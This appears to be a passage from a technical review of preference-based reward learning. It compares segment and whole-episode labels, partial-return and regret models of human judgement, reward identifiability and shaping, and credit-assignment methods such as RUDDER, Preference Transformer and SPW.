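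Even for episodes of equal length, the average partial return of their segments can mislead if important events happen near the start or end, because those steps appear in fewer segments. A 1,000-step run contains 951 segments of 50 steps. A step in the middle appears in 50 of them, but the last step appears in only one. If the only reward comes from completing the task on the last step, 950 of the 951 segments contain no reward. This effect can also reverse the ranking of two short episodes. With three-step segments, an episode with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 has an average partial return of 0.5, while one with rewards 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 has 0.75, although its total return is half as large.

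Episodes of unequal length cause a worse failure. Suppose one episode earns a return of 10 over 100 steps and another earns 5 over 10 steps, both at a steady rate. The first ranks higher, but any ten-step segment of it has a partial return of 1, while the only ten-step segment of the second has a partial return of 5. Every ten-step pair therefore inherits the wrong label, and sampling more pairs doesn't help. A reward model trained on these pairs would learn to give slower scoring a higher reward. In Breakout, the longer episode could come from a cautious player who keeps the ball in play and occasionally breaks a brick, and the shorter one from a player who breaks bricks quickly and soon loses. T-REX's robot episodes all lasted 1,000 steps, which rules this problem out, but its Atari recordings were full games, which can differ in length.

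Long tasks with several different parts raise another difficulty. One segment might show a player looking for a key and the other a player fighting an enemy, so the inherited label ranks one necessary activity above another. Crowley and colleagues think this helps explain why T-REX failed on Montezuma's Revenge and Hero.

### Comparing whole episodes

These errors disappear when the reward model compares the whole episodes that the judge ranked, because the label and the predicted sum then cover the same steps. If the judge ranked the episodes by return, the true reward orders every pair correctly, wherever in the episode the rewards fall. In the last numerical example, the sums are then 10 and 5, as they should be. The label still doesn't determine which steps earned the return.

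Brown and colleagues had to use full episodes for Enduro, a racing game in which the player scores by overtaking, because their agent could not score any points with short segments. They made 2,000 pairs of full episodes, removing up to five frames from the start of each recording and keeping only every third, fourth, fifth or sixth frame. This gives 24 slightly different versions of each recording, so whole episodes can provide thousands of training pairs, and each version still covers almost the entire episode. The resulting agent easily beat the best demonstration.

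One plausible reason is that a short stretch of Enduro shows little about the race. The demonstrations scored so little that many segments probably contained no overtaking. The researchers had also masked the dashboard's display of the car's position, and a road does not show past successes as a broken wall does. Enduro is only one game, though, and the number of pairs and the length of training changed along with the segments. T-REX also scored zero on Hero, but Brown and colleagues kept short segments there, so their results do not show whether whole episodes would have helped.

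Crowley and colleagues compared whole episodes throughout, keeping one state in every 40 to save computation. This also let them check the labels, which came from ranking runs by noise, as in D-REX. They discarded any pair in which the supposedly better run had a lower score or a worse result. That check would make less sense for segments, because a game's final score may have little to do with what happens in any one of them. Crowley and colleagues also added a penalty on sudden changes in reward, because the skipped states get no direct training.

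On capture-the-flag, their predicted returns followed the true scores much more closely than D-REX's did, including for runs better than any used in training. But they also added a training loss that ranks the final state of a win above any starting state and the final state of a defeat below any starting state. They tested versions without that loss, without the label check and without the penalty on sudden changes, but they did not test segments in place of whole episodes, so the improvement cannot be credited to whole episodes alone. They did not train an agent on the learned reward. The boats they raced on the Charles River in Boston used a policy cloned from human demonstrations, and had one win, one defeat and one draw.

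### Labels from someone who watched the segment

Clips can be labelled directly instead of inheriting the whole episode's label. The people who compared clips for Christiano and colleagues had watched those clips, so they judged the same steps whose predicted rewards the model adds up. But the Bradley-Terry loss assumes that people judge a clip by its partial return, and they may also consider what is likely to happen next.

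Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, illustrate the problem with two cars. One is speeding toward a brick wall, but the segment ends just before it crashes. The other starts in a position where a crash is likely and escapes with only a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return because it has not yet been penalized, but most people would probably say the second car drove better.

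Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its *regret*, meaning how much its decisions cost compared with the best possible ones. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected return obtainable from state $s$ onwards, and let $\Sigma$ be the segment's partial return. If actions have predictable results, the regret is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[\Sigma + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right]$$

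The regret model keeps the logistic form of the Bradley-Terry model but uses the difference in regret instead of the difference in partial return, so the segment with less regret is more likely to be preferred.

Suppose a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape has a reward of −1. The first car starts in a safe state with a value of 0, receives a reward of 0 and ends in a state with a value of −100, so its regret is 100. The second car can do no better than a scrape, so its starting state has a value of −1. It receives a reward of −1 and ends in a safe state with a value of 0, so its regret is 0. The partial return model predicts that a judge will choose the first car, which is about to crash, 73 per cent of the time, whereas the regret model predicts that the judge will almost always choose the second.

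The models can also disagree when partial returns are equal. In a task that gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, any two steps have a partial return of −2. An agent that starts five steps from the goal has a regret of 0 if it moves two steps towards the goal. If it moves two steps away, it ends up seven steps from the goal, so its regret is $-5-(-2-7)=4$.

### When the two models agree

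The difference in regret between segments 2 and 1 has three parts:

$$\text{regret}_2-\text{regret}_1 = (\Sigma_1-\Sigma_2) + \left[V^*(s^1_{\text{end}})-V^*(s^2_{\text{end}})\right] - \left[V^*(s^1_{\text{start}})-V^*(s^2_{\text{start}})\right]$$

If both segments start in the same state, the last bracket is zero. If both end in terminal states, after which no reward is possible, the middle bracket is also zero. Only the difference in partial return remains, so the two models make the same predictions. Whole episodes that start in the same state meet these conditions if the task has a definite end and actions have predictable results.

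When outcomes depend on chance, the models disagree again, even about whole episodes. A person who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high return but has still made a bad bet. Knox and colleagues therefore define regret in these tasks by each action's expected result instead of what happened. They suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on how the researcher asks.

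### How well does regret describe people?

Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 judgements from 50 people, who compared short trips by a delivery van on a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and roads, coins and roadblocks added or subtracted a point or two. The participants first learned these values as amounts of money and drove the van themselves. The prediction loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. Regret described the judgements better, but a loss of 0.57 means that the model typically assigned the observed answer a probability of only about 57 per cent.

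In a more direct test that held the difference in partial return fixed, people still tended to choose the segment that improved the van's prospects more. This supports the idea that they consider where a segment starts and ends.

The choice of model mattered most when there was little data. With several hundred judgements or more, both models led to near-optimal driving, but when Knox and colleagues divided the data into sets of about 18 to 91 judgements, the regret model did so more often. They had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the partial return model, which did worse than a van moving at random without them. However, the participants knew the exact rewards in a small, predictable world. The regret model assumes that people can tell what the best action would have been, which may be much harder for someone watching a complicated robot.

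Other work also finds that people look beyond the displayed rewards. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) showed five volunteers the sum of rewards above each robot clip. For pairs like one illustrated in the paper, most volunteers still chose the clip with the lower sum because the other looked clumsy or indirect. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to text, arguing that people may prefer unfinished reasoning that has earned no reward yet if they can see it leading to a good answer.

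Some researchers prefer a model between the two. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the *bootstrapped return*, which is the partial return plus the value a person expects from the final state, without subtracting the value of the starting state. It favours the car that escapes with a scrape, with a score of −1 against −100. But it also gives a high score to any segment that starts next to the goal. *SP3O* (2026) also includes the value of what comes after the segment, and presents this as a way to correct partial return without all the assumptions of the regret model.

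### The case for whole-trajectory preferences

In their work on repairing faulty reward functions, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared whole trajectories because segments were impractical to label. They used a program to simulate human judgements, and evidence from the delivery task suggested that judgements of segments should be based on regret. Regret depends on the value of the best possible policy from each state, which took too much computation to find in their simulations of epidemics, traffic and diabetes. Partial return would have been easy to compute, but would have produced labels unlike those people give. Their whole trajectories start and end in the same states, so the values of those states cancel when two trajectories are compared, and the difference in summed reward is enough.

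Comparing whole episodes can also show which behavior is better when comparing segments cannot, even if the judge follows the partial return model perfectly. Knox and colleagues prove this with small tasks. In one of them, roughly, an agent can give up immediately for a reward of −10 or finish the task in two steps, each with a reward of −4. Finishing is better because its total reward is −8. If each step had a reward of −6, finishing would total −12 and giving up would be better. A judge who compares single steps without error gives the same answers in both cases, because −4 and −6 are both higher than −10, but a judge who compares complete attempts prefers finishing in the first case and giving up in the second.

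Comparing segments of equal length also can't reveal a constant added to the reward at every step, because it adds the same amount to both totals. But such a constant can change the best policy. In the task that gives −1 point per step, adding 2 makes the reward +1 per step, and the agent does best by avoiding the goal forever. Matching lengths therefore removes the length shortcut, but it also removes the evidence about whether a longer attempt is better. Whole episodes of different lengths can supply that evidence.

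Labelling whole trajectories makes credit assignment harder. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues concede that shorter segments would make it easier to find the steps responsible for an outcome, and they suspect that using whole trajectories explains some of the noise in their results. They accept this because they want to test whether a method can repair a reward without also testing how it handles unrealistic labels. Segment labels do not always help in practice, though. In *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (2026), robot policies trained with one quality label per trajectory succeeded in 84.3 per cent of attempts at one task, compared with 48.0 per cent when the labels came from scores on short windows.

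Because of memory limits, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had to split each 5,760-step diabetes episode into three segments of 1,920 steps. The program then labelled each segment by its own rewards rather than the whole episode's, but this was the partial return model that they had wanted to avoid. They also discounted later rewards by 1 per cent per step, so about 95 per cent of the total weight in each segment fell on its first 300 steps.

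### Teaching people to follow a preference model

Researchers can try to change how people judge instead of changing the model to fit people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of doing this with the delivery task, each against a control group.

In one experiment, people saw each segment's partial return or regret while making the comparison. Their answers moved towards whichever model the displayed number came from, and the learned rewards led to near-optimal driving more often. This shows that people can be influenced, but the method is impractical because anyone who can calculate these numbers already knows the reward.

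In another experiment, people learned to calculate partial return or regret themselves and practised with feedback. Each group had ten people, who judged 50 pairs. Both kinds of training brought the answers closer to the intended model, but only regret training improved the learned reward. The rewards learned from the partial-return group's answers did comparatively poorly. Closer agreement with the assumed model is therefore not enough if the resulting judgements carry less information about what to do.

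Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained people on the delivery van and asked them to judge a spaceship game with different rewards. This is closer to real use, where nobody can write down the reward for the target task. Training in partial return carried over to the new game, but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect that learning to estimate regret and then learning a new game tired people out.

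The simplest method was to change the question, for example by replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with wording suited to one of the models. This needed no training and moved answers in the intended direction, but the effect was statistically significant only for some combinations of model and task.

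## What do whole-episode comparisons leave undecided, and what does that cost?

A comparison of two whole episodes shows only which one has the higher total reward. It doesn't show how each total is divided among the steps, but the reward model still has to assign a reward to every step. The division therefore depends on the other episodes in the training data and on which patterns the network learns first. Some wrong divisions are harmless because they lead to the same behaviour as the true reward, but others produce an agent that behaves wrongly, and the training loss can be equally low in both cases.

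### Two events that always occur together

Suppose that picking up a key and opening a door are worth 10 points in total, and that every recorded player who takes the key also opens the door. The recordings can show at most that the two rewards add up to 10. A model fits the recordings equally well whether it gives all 10 points to the key, 5 to each event, or 100 to the key and −90 to the door.

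The judge has no influence on which of these answers training produces. Training adjusts the reward for every step of an episode equally, so a model with one adjustable number per event, both starting at zero, ends up with 5 and 5. A neural network will probably assign more reward to whichever event looks more distinctive on the screen.

This ambiguity becomes a problem when an agent can take the key without going to the door. If all the reward is on the key, the agent gains nothing by continuing to the door. In a level with several keys, it would collect them and ignore the door.

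### Solving for the rewards

A recording of a player who takes the key but never reaches the door would remove the ambiguity. Here are three episodes with known returns, and with falls as a third kind of event:

| Episode | Keys | Doors | Falls | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Each row is a linear equation. From episode B, the key is worth 2 points. Subtracting B from A gives 8 for the door, and subtracting A from C gives −6 for two falls, or −3 each. We can recover these values without scores for individual steps because the episodes mix the events in different proportions. A fourth episode with two keys, two doors and a return of 20 would add no information, because its equation is A's multiplied by two.

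Solving for three unknown rewards takes three independent equations, so a model with a separate reward for each of a thousand situations would need a thousand. Reward models need fewer because they give similar-looking frames similar scores, which helps only if those frames should have the same reward.

Comparisons contain less information than returns. A Bradley-Terry judge who prefers B to A 73 per cent of the time reveals a difference in return of 1, but a judge who never makes a mistake reveals only the order. Knox and colleagues prove that the order can be too little to identify the best policy, even with unlimited comparisons. In their example, an agent chooses once between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble that is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. The outcomes rank in the same order whether the prize is worth 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is worth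 more than 10.

In principle, the judge's occasional mistakes would reveal the answer, but a Bradley-Terry judge would rank the safe option above the prize only about once in 8,100 comparisons if the prize is 9, and once in 60,000 if it is 11. Asking the judge to choose between the safe option and the gamble itself would be far quicker.

Knox and colleagues also tested this in ten small simulated grid worlds, where some squares gave a reward of 1,000 or −50 with equal probability. Learning from 3,000 comparisons based on partial return never led to near-optimal behaviour, with or without noise in the labels. It always did when the 1,000 was replaced with 1.

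### A constant added to every step

Adding the same constant to the reward at every step does not change which of two equal-length trajectories has the higher total, so the constant cannot be determined by comparing them. Such a constant can turn a penalty of 1 point per move into a reward of 1 point, which gives the agent a reason to avoid its goal.

The constant does no harm if every trajectory from a given state has the same length, as in the T-REX robot experiments, where every episode lasted 1,000 steps. It can do harm when a reward learned from equal-length trajectories is then used in a task that the agent can end early or prolong.

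Knox and colleagues had this problem in their delivery van task. On a scale where 0 is a van that moves at random and 1 is the best possible, the reward learned from their first 1,437 human judgements scored −12.7 with the partial return model and 0.999 with the regret model. The two segments in every pair had the same number of moves before the end of the task, so the judgements contained no evidence about whether an extra move was good or bad.

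Knox and colleagues repaired the partial return model by adding segments in which the van finishes early. To make each one, they took a segment that ended at the destination or at a sheep, cut one or two moves from its beginning, and padded the end with empty steps whose reward they fixed at zero. People then compared the new segment with the original. When Knox and colleagues removed only these pairs from the full dataset, the score fell back to −12.7.

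Fixing the reward at zero after the episode ends gives the other rewards a reference point, but it assumes that people see the time afterwards as worthless. They may not, if finishing one delivery frees the van for the next. Other common remedies choose a constant without any input from the judge. Christiano and colleagues, for example, shifted their learned rewards to an average of zero. This was safe because they had removed variable-length episodes, but in a task that can end early, there is no particular reason to set the average reward to zero.

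### Shaping that cancels

*Potential-based shaping* changes the reward at nearly every step and still leaves the best policy alone. It gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward of each step:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

(With discounting, $\Phi(s')$ is multiplied by $\gamma$.) Suppose four steps have rewards 0, 0, 0 and 10, and the five states have potentials 0, 3, 6, 9 and 0. The shaped rewards are 3, 3, 3 and 1, which also add up to 10. The potentials in the middle cancel, so shaping changes the total only by the last potential minus the first. If all episodes start at the same potential and end at zero, shaping cannot change any comparison between them.

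Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that unlimited comparisons of complete trajectories leave only three things undecided: shaping, the overall scale of the rewards, and the rewards for transitions that no trajectory can reach. None of these affects the best policy in the same environment. An added constant is not among them because terminal states in this setup have a reward of zero, which is the reference point that Knox and colleagues had to add.

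Demonstrations leave a similar gap. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that they determine the reward only up to shaping and changes to the reward for events that the expert's policy never produces.

Shaping also explains when moving reward from the door to the key causes a problem. If the true rewards are 2 for the key and 8 for the door, giving all 10 points to the key is the same as giving the state of holding the key a potential of 8. This is harmless as long as the potential returns to zero at the end of the episode, which means an episode that ends with the door still shut must lose those 8 points. No recording shows such an episode, so nothing trains the model to apply the penalty.

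A shaped reward can be easier to learn from than the true one. Christiano and colleagues' agents, trained with 1,400 simulated labels, did slightly better on the robot tasks than agents trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, so the agents got useful feedback sooner.

Comparing segments of episodes rules out more shaped versions of the reward than comparing whole episodes does, because segments start and end in states with different potentials. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proves that if people judge partial trajectories by bootstrapped return, their choices determine the reward except for its scale and an added constant.

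### From totals to step rewards

All this concerns unlimited data. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask how many episodes it takes to recover usable step rewards from totals. Their method starts from $n$ recorded episodes of $H$ steps, each labelled with its total reward $R$, and looks for step rewards whose sums match the totals:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \sum_{\text{episodes}} \left(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h) - R\right)^2$$

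It then writes these step rewards into a second set of recordings, and any algorithm that needs a reward at every step can train on them. For a policy $\pi$, the gap between its predicted and its true expected return is at most about

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of failure. The true reward must be among the candidates. Doubling the length of the episodes multiplies the number needed by eight, which is expensive but far from exponential.

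The crucial assumption is about coverage, which $C$ measures. $C$ is the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, of how often the policy takes an action in a state to how often the recordings do. In a corridor of 20 rooms, each with two doors to the next room, recorded players who chose at random used each door half the time, so $C$ is 2 for a policy that always goes left. But the complete route of 20 left doors appears in only about one recording in a million. Earlier analyses relied on the coverage of complete routes, so learning from totals looked hopeless for long tasks.

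Surprisingly, the method works even though errors within an episode can cancel. A reward that is 5 too high in the first half of an episode and 5 too low in the second half gives the right total. But if the recordings enter and leave the same room by many different routes, the error on each route in has to cancel the error on every route out. This is possible only if the error is nearly the same for every route in. Such an error depends only on the room, so it amounts to reward shaping and does little harm.

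Jia and colleagues prove a similar bound for pairs of trajectories with Bradley-Terry labels, but with an extra factor of $V e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the highest possible return. Raising $V$ from 1 to 2 makes the bound about 15 times larger, so the same guarantee requires more than 200 times as many comparisons. This happens for the same reason the gamble was hard to judge. When two returns are far apart, comparing them nearly always gives the same answer.

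Training on exact totals does not always produce a better model than training on comparisons. Christiano and colleagues tried both with simulated labels. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in scale that the totals were hard to fit. In Atari, neither was consistently better.

The coverage assumption is a poor match for learning from bad demonstrations. An agent that outplays its demonstrators reaches states they rarely or never reached, such as a Space Invaders screen with no aliens left. $C$ is then enormous or infinite, and the theorem guarantees nothing. When T-REX extrapolates successfully, it is because its network generalises well to unfamiliar frames.

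An agent that collects new labelled episodes while it learns can improve its own coverage. For this setting, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that fits the reward and the value of each state together, and extends it to preferences. The number of episodes the algorithm needs also grows with $H^3$, about $H$ times as many as with step rewards. The paper shows that if the agent fits the reward first and then uses it to guide exploration, it may never collect the episodes that would correct its mistake.

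They also construct two-step tasks in which the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number of reward features when only totals are available, but quadratically when step rewards are available. Long episodes are therefore not the only source of difficulty. Coverage must be very poor in these tasks, since good coverage would bring them under the general guarantee.

### How quickly the signal fades

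Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about long processes that end in a pass or a fail. The question is how many results it takes to tell whether step $t$ went well or badly. Each later step blurs the difference, leaving at most a fraction $\eta$ of it, where $\eta$ is less than 1. Emadi proves that any test based on the results needs at least

$$n \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

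of them, where $\Delta^2$ measures how different the two possibilities are just after step $t$ and $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error. The number grows exponentially with the distance from the step to the end.

For example, suppose a process is always in either a good or a bad state, and each later step has a 5 per cent chance of switching it to the other. The process passes if it ends in the good state. After ten more steps, a process that started good is 35 percentage points more likely to pass than one that started bad. After fifty, the difference is half a percentage point, and detecting it takes tens of thousands of results.

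Solving the bound for distance gives a *critical horizon*, the greatest distance from the end at which a given number of results can still be informative. With $\eta = 0.9$ and $\Delta^2 = 0.1$, the critical horizon is about 22 steps for a hundred results and about 110 for a million. With $\eta = 0.7$, it is only 32 steps for a million results. In simulated chains with 1,000 results, accuracy at identifying good and bad steps fell to chance at or before the predicted distance.

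Repeating the process from the same point has limited benefit because the repetitions tend to share mistakes. If the correlation between their results is 0.2, 500 repetitions are only as informative as five independent ones.

### Why the two results are compatible

Emadi attributes this to coverage. In a long process where any step can fail, $C$ grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the bound of Jia and colleagues does too. The same happens when the state includes everything that has happened so far, as it does for a language model that writes one word at a time. Different beginnings then never lead to the same state, so covering the states is as hard as covering complete trajectories.

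But coverage cannot be the whole explanation, because the signal still fades in the process that switches between good and bad, where both states are common at every step. The information used also differs. Emadi's bound applies to tests that use only the final results, while the method of Jia and colleagues also uses the states in between. In the switching process, this method has to learn only that ending in the good state earns the reward, which is easy. The recorded states then show how each step changes the chance of ending in the good state.

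The two results also use different measures of success. Jia and colleagues bound the error in a policy's expected return, so a learner that ignores a step worth half a percentage point loses at most half a point. In the switching process, the early steps that are impossible to judge also have little effect on the return.

That is not reassuring when every step has to be right. If 50 steps each succeed 90 per cent of the time, the whole process succeeds only 0.5 per cent of the time. One early mistake reduces this to zero, which is again a difference of half a percentage point but here removes the entire chance of success.

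### How long should the compared stretch be?

Knox and colleagues tested segments of 1 to 20 steps in 30 small grid worlds, with between 3 and 3,000 simulated comparisons. Under the partial return model, longer segments led to near-optimal behaviour more often. The rank correlation between length and success averaged 0.80 with error-free labels and 0.51 with noisy ones. Under the regret model, length made little or no difference.

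This favours long segments more than most real tasks would. Simulated labels took the same effort at every length, so longer segments covered more steps per label. The reward was also a weighted sum of a few known features, which makes credit assignment as easy as in the table of keys and doors. Knox and colleagues expect a trade-off in which longer segments contain more information, but that information is harder to use.

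Christiano and colleagues compared clips with single frames on the simulated robots, using 700 simulated labels. Single frames did much worse, and the researchers estimate that single frames would have needed significantly more comparisons to match the clips. One likely reason is that little happens in a single frame.

Christiano and colleagues also found that longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, the time per comparison grew roughly linearly with clip length. The researchers therefore chose the shortest clips for which this was true, which lasted one to two seconds and took three to five seconds to judge. They suspect that short clips of Q*bert are confusing, which may be why the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level.

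To see why a middle length makes sense, suppose a person needs three seconds to take in a pair and then watches both clips side by side:

| Clip length | Comparisons per hour | Play covered on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 1,161 | 2 minutes |
| 1 second | 900 | 15 minutes |
| 2 seconds | 720 | 24 minutes |
| 10 seconds | 277 | 46 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 57 | 57 minutes |

Lengthening clips from 0.1 to 2 seconds reduces the number of comparisons by 38 per cent but covers twelve times as much play. Lengthening them from 10 to 60 seconds reduces the number by 79 per cent and covers only a quarter more play, while each label must account for six times as many steps. The experience of Christiano and colleagues fits this pattern. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work by Akrour and colleagues, which used whole trajectories, in less than ten times as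 much human time, though on different tasks.

When whole-episode labels already exist, as they do for recordings with a score or a success mark, the remaining question is whether to collect more feedback. In Emadi's model, if a check is added part-way through, a step's effect has to last only until the next check. Even spacing is best if every step blurs the signal equally. In the 50-step switching process, with four evenly spaced checks, no step is more than ten steps from the next check, and the difference to detect grows from half a percentage point to 35 percentage points.

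## How can credit for single steps be recovered from labels on longer stretches?

Recovering credit for single steps requires an extra assumption, because many ways of dividing a segment's total reward among its steps fit the labels equally well. A researcher can assume that similar states earn similar rewards, that judges react to a few decisive moments, or that the important steps are those that change the predicted outcome. Some recent methods avoid the problem by working only with whole segments.

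Policy learning algorithms benefit from credit for single steps because they adjust the probability of one action at a time. Suppose every step of a 100-step episode gains or loses 1 point at random, except for one step where the agent chooses between an action that gains a point and one that loses it. With a reward for each step, a single trial of each action shows which is better. With only the episode's total reward, the other 99 steps add noise with a standard deviation of about 10, and the agent needs about 200 episodes with each action before the difference of 2 points is twice its standard error. Some algorithms cannot run without a reward for every step, such as IQL (implicit Q-learning), which learns from fixed recordings.

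### Rewards fitted to a sum

An additive reward model, such as the one in T-REX, computes each step's reward from what is happening at that step and trains on the sum. Many ways of splitting a total among steps can fit the label equally well, and the model chooses among them by giving similar steps similar rewards. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) applies the idea to a program that makes twelve decisions a week and gets one weekly reward. The researchers predict each decision's share from a short list of features and fit the predictions so that each week's twelve shares add up to its reward. One feature counts only the walking steps that the researchers attribute to the program's action, so a decision gets no credit for walking that would have happened anyway.

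In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that an additive model trained on pairwise labels learned almost flat rewards within each segment of a simulated task, putting a lid on a box, while the true reward varied a great deal. They argue that the Bradley-Terry loss stops pushing two segments apart once the better one scores higher. The push actually fades gradually, but the effect is similar when segments are long. If every step of a 50-step segment scores 0.1 more than its counterpart in the worse segment, the returns already differ by 5, and the loss does little to make the model identify the steps that made the difference.

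### Learned weights on the steps

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, changed the sum itself. Their model gives each step a reward $\hat r_t$ and a weight $w_t$, and predicts the judge's choice from the weighted totals:

$$P(B \succ A) = \sigma\left(\sum_t w_t^B\,\hat r_t^B - \sum_t w_t^A\,\hat r_t^A\right)$$

The reward at step $t$ can depend on everything in the segment up to that step, while the weight can depend on the whole segment. The weights in a segment add up to 1. If they are held fixed, the push on each reward in the better segment becomes $w_t(1-P)$ instead of $1-P$, so a step with a weight of 0.5 gets fifty times the push of a step with a weight of 0.01. This assumes that people judge a clip by a few remarkable moments and that the network can find those moments from the labels. In a maze task, the weights spiked when the robot turned towards the goal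 and when it flipped over.

The weights add structure, but they also make it impossible to determine the step rewards from the labels alone. A weight of 0.5 on a reward of 2 contributes as much as a weight of 0.1 on a reward of 10. The difference between those rewards matters because the policy later trains on the unweighted reward.

The researchers themselves labelled pairs of segments and trained policies with IQL. The maze and walking scores are percentages of an expert's score, and the robot-arm scores are success rates. Each row is an average over four datasets.

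| Tasks | Labels per dataset | Additive model | Preference Transformer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 100 or 1,000 | 20.2 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopping and walking robots | 100 or 500 | 62.4 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 100 or 500 | 72.8 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The maze result is the strongest. For the hopping and walking robots, 18 of the 21 points gained come from one dataset, on which the additive model's scores varied very widely between runs. A third model, which remembered earlier steps but weighted them all equally, scored 24.3, 71.0 and 68.7. Memory alone therefore does not explain the gain in the maze, although the third model also used an older type of network.

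### Dividing the return

If the return of each episode is known, a program can divide it among the steps. The simplest rule gives every step an equal share and relies on averaging over many episodes to separate good steps from bad ones. RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues published in 2019, divides the return by forecast instead. As *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) describes it, a network predicts the final return $\hat G_t$ from the part of the episode seen so far, and each step earns the change in the prediction:

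$$\tilde r_t = \hat G_t - \hat G_{t-1}$$

The changes add up to the final prediction, which should match the true return.

Suppose a game awards 10 points for opening a door, which requires a key. Half the players find the key, and 80 per cent of those open the door. The forecast score is 4 at the start, 8 once a player has the key and 10 when the door opens, so finding the key gets 4 points of credit and opening the door gets 2. The remaining 4 points are the starting forecast and are not credited to any action. A player who finds the key but never opens the door loses 8 points of credit when the attempt ends. This method assumes that credit belongs to the step at which the result became more predictable, so the credit depends on who played. If every player with a key had opened the door, opening it would get no credit.

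*RREDCoT* (2026) states the ideal that RUDDER aims for, which is that each step's expected reward equals the change in expected return given the latest state and action. No further reward is then expected from later steps, so an agent can judge an action by its immediate reward. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) uses a graph of explanations instead of a forecast of the return. Its program passes a reward back from an event to the earlier events that explain it, and then to the events that explain those. This keeps the total reward the same, but it assigns credit correctly only if the explanations are correct.

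Pairwise labels provide no return to divide. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore divide the return that the reward model itself predicts. They train a second network to predict future states and record how much attention $\alpha_t$ it pays to each earlier step. The reward model trains on the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty for straying from these targets:

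$$\hat r_t^{\,\text{target}} = \alpha_t\,\hat G$$

The method assumes that the steps most useful for predicting what happens next are also those that decided the judge's preference. On average across tasks, it recovered 20 per cent more reward than its baselines on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and 15 per cent more on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated movement tasks. It reached an 80 per cent success rate on Meta-World with as few as half the labels the baselines needed.

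Attention weights indicate that a step mattered, but not whether it helped or hurt. Because they are never negative, every target in a segment has the same sign as the segment's predicted return. A fall is very informative about what comes next, so it gets a large weight. If the segment's predicted return is positive, the penalty then pushes the fall's reward upwards, and only the comparison labels can correct this.

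### Steps that resemble an expert's

Gao and colleagues take the weights from a demonstration instead. For each step of a labelled segment, their method, SPW (Search-Based Preference Weighting), finds the most similar state and action in an expert's recording and measures the distance $d_t$ between them. The weights are

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(-d_t/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(-d_k/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. With the setting that worked best, $\tau = 0.7$, steps at distances of 0.1, 1 and 2 get weights of 0.74, 0.21 and 0.05. These weights go into the same formula as the Preference Transformer's, but they are fixed before training, so the reward model cannot trade a larger weight for a smaller reward.

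SPW is based on the assumption that the steps resembling the expert's are the ones that matter. This is reasonable when the better segment is better because of something done right, but less reasonable when the worse segment contains a mistake. An expert's recording has nothing similar to the mistake, so the mistake gets a small weight and the reward model learns little about it.

The researchers tested SPW on eight Meta-World tasks with one expert demonstration. The table averages the success rates over the tasks.

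| Method | 100 labels | 200 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model | 45% | 42% |
| Preference Transformer | 34% | 39% |
| Additive model, policy first cloned from the demonstration | 41% | 41% |
| Additive model, demonstration also ranked above other runs | 47% | 45% |
| SPW | 62% | 69% |

The third and fourth methods also had the demonstration, so SPW's lead does not come merely from having more data. On the box task with 100 labels, success rose from 2 per cent with the additive model to 47 per cent with SPW. Most results varied by more than 10 points between the five runs, but the average gain is large. The Preference Transformer's low scores suggest that its success in the maze does not carry over to every kind of task.

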